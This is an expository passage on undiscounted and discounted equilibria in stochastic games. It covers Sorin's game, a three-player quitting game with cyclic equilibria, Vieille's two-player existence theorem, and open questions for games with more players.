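Player 1's payoffs are those of the Big Match with L and R exchanged, so she can guarantee nearly 1/2 and player 2 can hold her to 1/2. Player 2 can guarantee 2/3 by picking L with probability 1/3 at every step. His expected payoff is then 2/3 per step while she continues and 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 if she stops.

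With discounting, the game has an equilibrium in which he tosses a fair coin at every step and she stops with probability λ/(2+λ). Its payoffs are (1/2, 2/3) for every λ, and Sorin showed that every other equilibrium of the discounted game has the same payoffs. As λ goes to 0, these strategies converge to a fair coin for him and "never stop" for her. Under the average payoff, that pair gives him only 1/2, and Thuijsman points out that it can't be an equilibrium because he would get 1 by always picking R.

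Player 2 gets 1/6 less under the limit strategies because player 1 never stops. He expects 1/2 per step while the game is running and 1 per step once she has stopped against his coin. For every λ, exactly one third of the discount weight falls on the steps from her stop onwards, so he expects 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. If she never stops, he expects only 1/2. Player 1 expects 1/2 per step both before and after stopping, so her payoff is the same in either case.

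No stationary pair does better. If she stops with a fixed positive probability, his best reply is always L, which gives him 2 and her 0. If she never stops, his best reply is always R, which gives him 1 and her 0. In both cases she would gain by changing her strategy, and checking his near-best replies shows that no stationary pair is an ε-equilibrium for ε below 1/3. Letting her stopping probability depend on the stage doesn't help her. If she eventually stops with total probability s, whatever the timing, he can play L until the remaining chance of a stop is negligible and R from then on. He gets almost 1 + s, and she gets almost nothing, although she could have guaranteed herself nearly 1/2.

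### Which payoffs are possible in Sorin's game

According to Thuijsman, Sorin proved that the payoffs of ε-equilibria, as ε goes to 0, fill the line segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3). The discounted payoff (1/2, 2/3) is not on this segment, so even very patient players have exact discounted equilibria whose payoffs aren't close to any undiscounted equilibrium payoff.

The two payoffs add up to 1 at every step until player 1 stops the game, but the players can guarantee 1/2 and 2/3, which add up to 7/6. If play reached a point where a stop had become very unlikely, at least one player would expect less than their guarantee and would deviate. So in an ε-equilibrium player 1 is almost certain to stop eventually. The payoffs then lie close to the line between (0, 2) and (1, 0), and Sorin's segment is the part of this line that gives each player at least their guarantee.

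To reach the payoff pair (a, 2−2a), where a is between 1/2 and 2/3, player 2 picks L with probability 1−a at every step. Player 1 stops with a tiny probability δ at every step and tracks how often player 2 picks L. If that frequency drifts too far from 1−a, player 1 switches to a punishment strategy that holds player 2's payoff to little more than 2/3.

- Player 1 expects a from stopping and 1−a per step from continuing. Since a is at least 1/2, she can't gain by changing the time at which she stops.
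- Player 2 would like to pick L more often, since she might stop at any moment. But if her test exposes him within N steps and δ = 1/N², the chance that she stops before then is at most 1/N. After that he gets about 2/3, which is no more than the 2−2a he had.

The players need memory only to deter deviations, since the same stationary choices without the counting also give (a, 2−2a). Solan's *Acceptable Strategy Profiles in Stochastic Games* (2018) studies strategies that need only give each patient player at least the payoff the others could hold them to, up to ε. In games with one non-absorbing state, stationary strategies can always achieve this. In general, each player needs no more memory states than the number of game states times the number of players.

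### Three players who take turns to quit

A three-player game can lack a stationary equilibrium even when the players have nothing to monitor. In an example that Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze published in 1997, each player continues or quits at every step, and the game ends as soon as anyone quits.

| Who quits | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| nobody | 0, 0, 0; play again |
| player 1 | 1, 3, 0 |
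| player 2 | 0, 1, 3 |
| player 3 | 3, 0, 1 |
| players 1 and 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| players 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| players 3 and 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 |

The payoffs are symmetric if we seat the players in a circle, with player 1 following player 3. A player who quits gets 1, or 0 if the player before them quits at the same step. If only one player quits, the next player gets 3 and the one before gets 0.

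Suppose each player quits with a fixed probability at every step. If player 3 never quits, player 1 gets 1 by quitting and 0 by waiting, so she quits at once. Player 2 then prefers to continue and collect 3. Player 3 therefore gets 0 but would get 1 by quitting, so this is not an equilibrium. By symmetry, all three players must quit with positive probability in a stationary equilibrium. Nobody can quit for certain, because the next player would then never quit.

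So each player must be indifferent between quitting and continuing. Player 1 expects 1−c if she quits. If she always continues, she expects c(3−2b)/(b+c−bc). These are equal when

b = c(2+c)/(1+c²),

which is larger than c whenever c is between 0 and 1. The same condition for player 2 makes c larger than a, and for player 3 it makes a larger than b. The three conditions contradict each other, so there is no stationary equilibrium.

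The same problem arises for approximate equilibria, even if all the probabilities are tiny. In that case two players almost never quit together, and indifference requires b to be about 2c, c about 2a and a about 2b, which can't all hold when the probabilities are positive. If a = b = c, for instance, each player expects about 4/3, but a player who stopped quitting would expect about 3/2.

Discounting removes the contradiction because it reduces the value of delayed payoffs. For small λ, the discounted game has a symmetric stationary equilibrium in which each player quits with probability about λ and has an expected payoff of about 1. As λ goes to 0, these strategies converge to a profile in which nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0, and any player could get 1 by quitting.

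The undiscounted game does have an exact equilibrium, in which the players take turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at step 1, player 2 does so at step 2 and player 3 at step 3, and then the cycle starts again. In any cycle, player 1 is twice as likely as player 2 to end the game, and player 2 twice as likely as player 3. So they end it with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the expected payoffs at the beginning are

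[4·(1, 3, 0) + 2·(0, 1, 3) + (3, 0, 1)] / 7 = (1, 2, 1).

If player 1 doesn't quit at step 1, the same situation recurs with every role shifted by one seat, and the expected payoffs become (1, 1, 2). Solan, in *Uniform Equilibrium*, checks the first step for each player:

| Player | Quits at step 1 | Continues at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1 |

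No player gains by deviating at this step, and by symmetry the same is true at every other step. If one player deviates forever, the other two still end the game with probability 1, so deviating repeatedly doesn't help either.

These strategies are Markov, and more memory would be useless to the players because only one history is possible while the game is running, the one in which nobody has quit. The players need a clock here, whereas in Sorin's game player 1 needs a record of past actions and a clock is useless to her.

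Player 1 could also spread her quitting over many steps, as long as the total probability is 1/2. Over those steps, player 2's expected payoff falls from 2 to 1, the amount he could get by quitting himself, and then his turn begins. Flesch and his co-authors proved that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the points on the edges of the triangle with corners (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1).

### Two players: Vieille's theorem

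Sorin's game has approximate equilibria, and in 1989 Vrieze and Thuijsman extended their construction to all two-player games with one non-absorbing state. About a decade later, Vieille's *Two-Player Stochastic Games I* and a companion paper proved that every finite two-player stochastic game has an equilibrium payoff, which assigns a pair of payoffs to each starting state. For every ε > 0, some pair of strategies gives payoffs within ε of these in all sufficiently long games, and neither player can get more than ε above their own by deviating. The same strategies work for all small discount rates. In general they depend on the history, as they must in Sorin's game and the Big Match.

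Vieille's first paper reduces the problem to general-sum versions of Everett's recursive games. He looks at the limits of discounted-optimal strategies in the two zero-sum games where one player maximises their own payoff and the other tries to minimise it. Then he looks for sets of states that the players can handle as a unit. Two kinds matter most:

- In a solvable set, the players can keep moving around the set and average at least as much as either would expect after deviating and being punished.
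- In a controlled set, one player can leave by playing an unusual action with a small probability, and the exit gives both players at least that much.

The initial state of Sorin's game is a controlled set. If player 1 stops while player 2 plays each action with probability 1/2, their expected payoffs are (1/2, 1), while punishment would leave them with about (1/2, 2/3). In both kinds of set, the players stay close to a stationary pair, test each other's action frequencies, and switch to near-optimal strategies from the Mertens-Neyman theorem if a test fails. Vieille's second paper then solves recursive games in which player 2's final payoffs are positive and he can force play to end.

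*Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* (Flesch and Solan, 2022) extends the theorem to every bounded, measurable payoff function that ignores any finite initial stretch of play. In this setting, the proof cannot start from discounted-optimal strategies, and the near-optimal strategies may be far from stationary. Checking action frequencies is then not enough to detect deviations, so Flesch and Solan construct more general tests.

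### Three or more players

Nobody has found a finite stochastic game without ε-equilibria, but no proof covers all games with three or more players. According to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, the question was still open in July 2026. The cases where ε-equilibria are known to exist include irreducible games, turn-based games and three-player games with one non-absorbing state, the last of which Solan proved in 1999.

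Solan caps each player's running payoff in a discounted game at the level to which the others can hold that player, then follows the game's stationary equilibria as λ goes to 0. If play under the limit strategies is certain to end, those strategies give an almost stationary equilibrium. If play might continue forever, either the running payoffs are high enough for threats to sustain, or the players should leave. They can leave through a cycle, as in the game of three quitters, or through a single lottery over exits.

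This approach can fail with four players. Solan describes a four-player game, constructed with Vieille, in which no equilibrium stays close to a stationary profile. The game has ε-equilibria, but *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (2017) reports that for small ε none of them is stationary, and in each of them more than one player may quit at the same time. In 2017, nobody knew whether every four-player quitting game has ε-equilibria.

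In 2001, Solan and Vieille found a different method for some quitting games with many players. They work backwards through a sequence of payoff vectors instead of following discounted equilibria. Each vector is an approximate equilibrium payoff of a single step in which the players expect to get the next vector if nobody quits. The method works if a lone quitter always gets 1 and a player who quits with others gets at most 1. The resulting strategies are cyclic, but the cycle may grow longer as ε shrinks.

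*Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) extends this method to games with any number of players and actions. The players get nothing until the game ends, and positive payoffs when it does. Two combinations of actions are neighbours if neither can end the game and they differ in only one player's action. A group consists of all combinations connected by chains of neighbours. The paper proves that an equilibrium payoff exists if no group is a product set, which is a set containing every combination of some chosen actions for each player. In such a game, every group contains a combination from which two or more players can end the game by changing their actions together, although none of them could do so alone. The result doesn't cover the game of three quitters, because its only group, the single combination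 in which everyone continues, is a product set.

Another approach lets the players observe random signals. In 2020 Solan and Solan proved that every quitting game has ε-equilibria if all players see a fresh public random signal before each step. Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, show that the game's own randomness can replace the signal. They study stopping games, which are quitting games whose payoffs may also depend on the step and on chance events that everyone observes. If these events keep providing new randomness, as when the players watch a coin toss at every step, ε-equilibria exist for any number of players. With three players they exist even without this condition, and for more than three Simon and colleagues leave the question open. In continuous time, approximate equilibria can fail to exist, as in a three-player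 stopping game from 2005.
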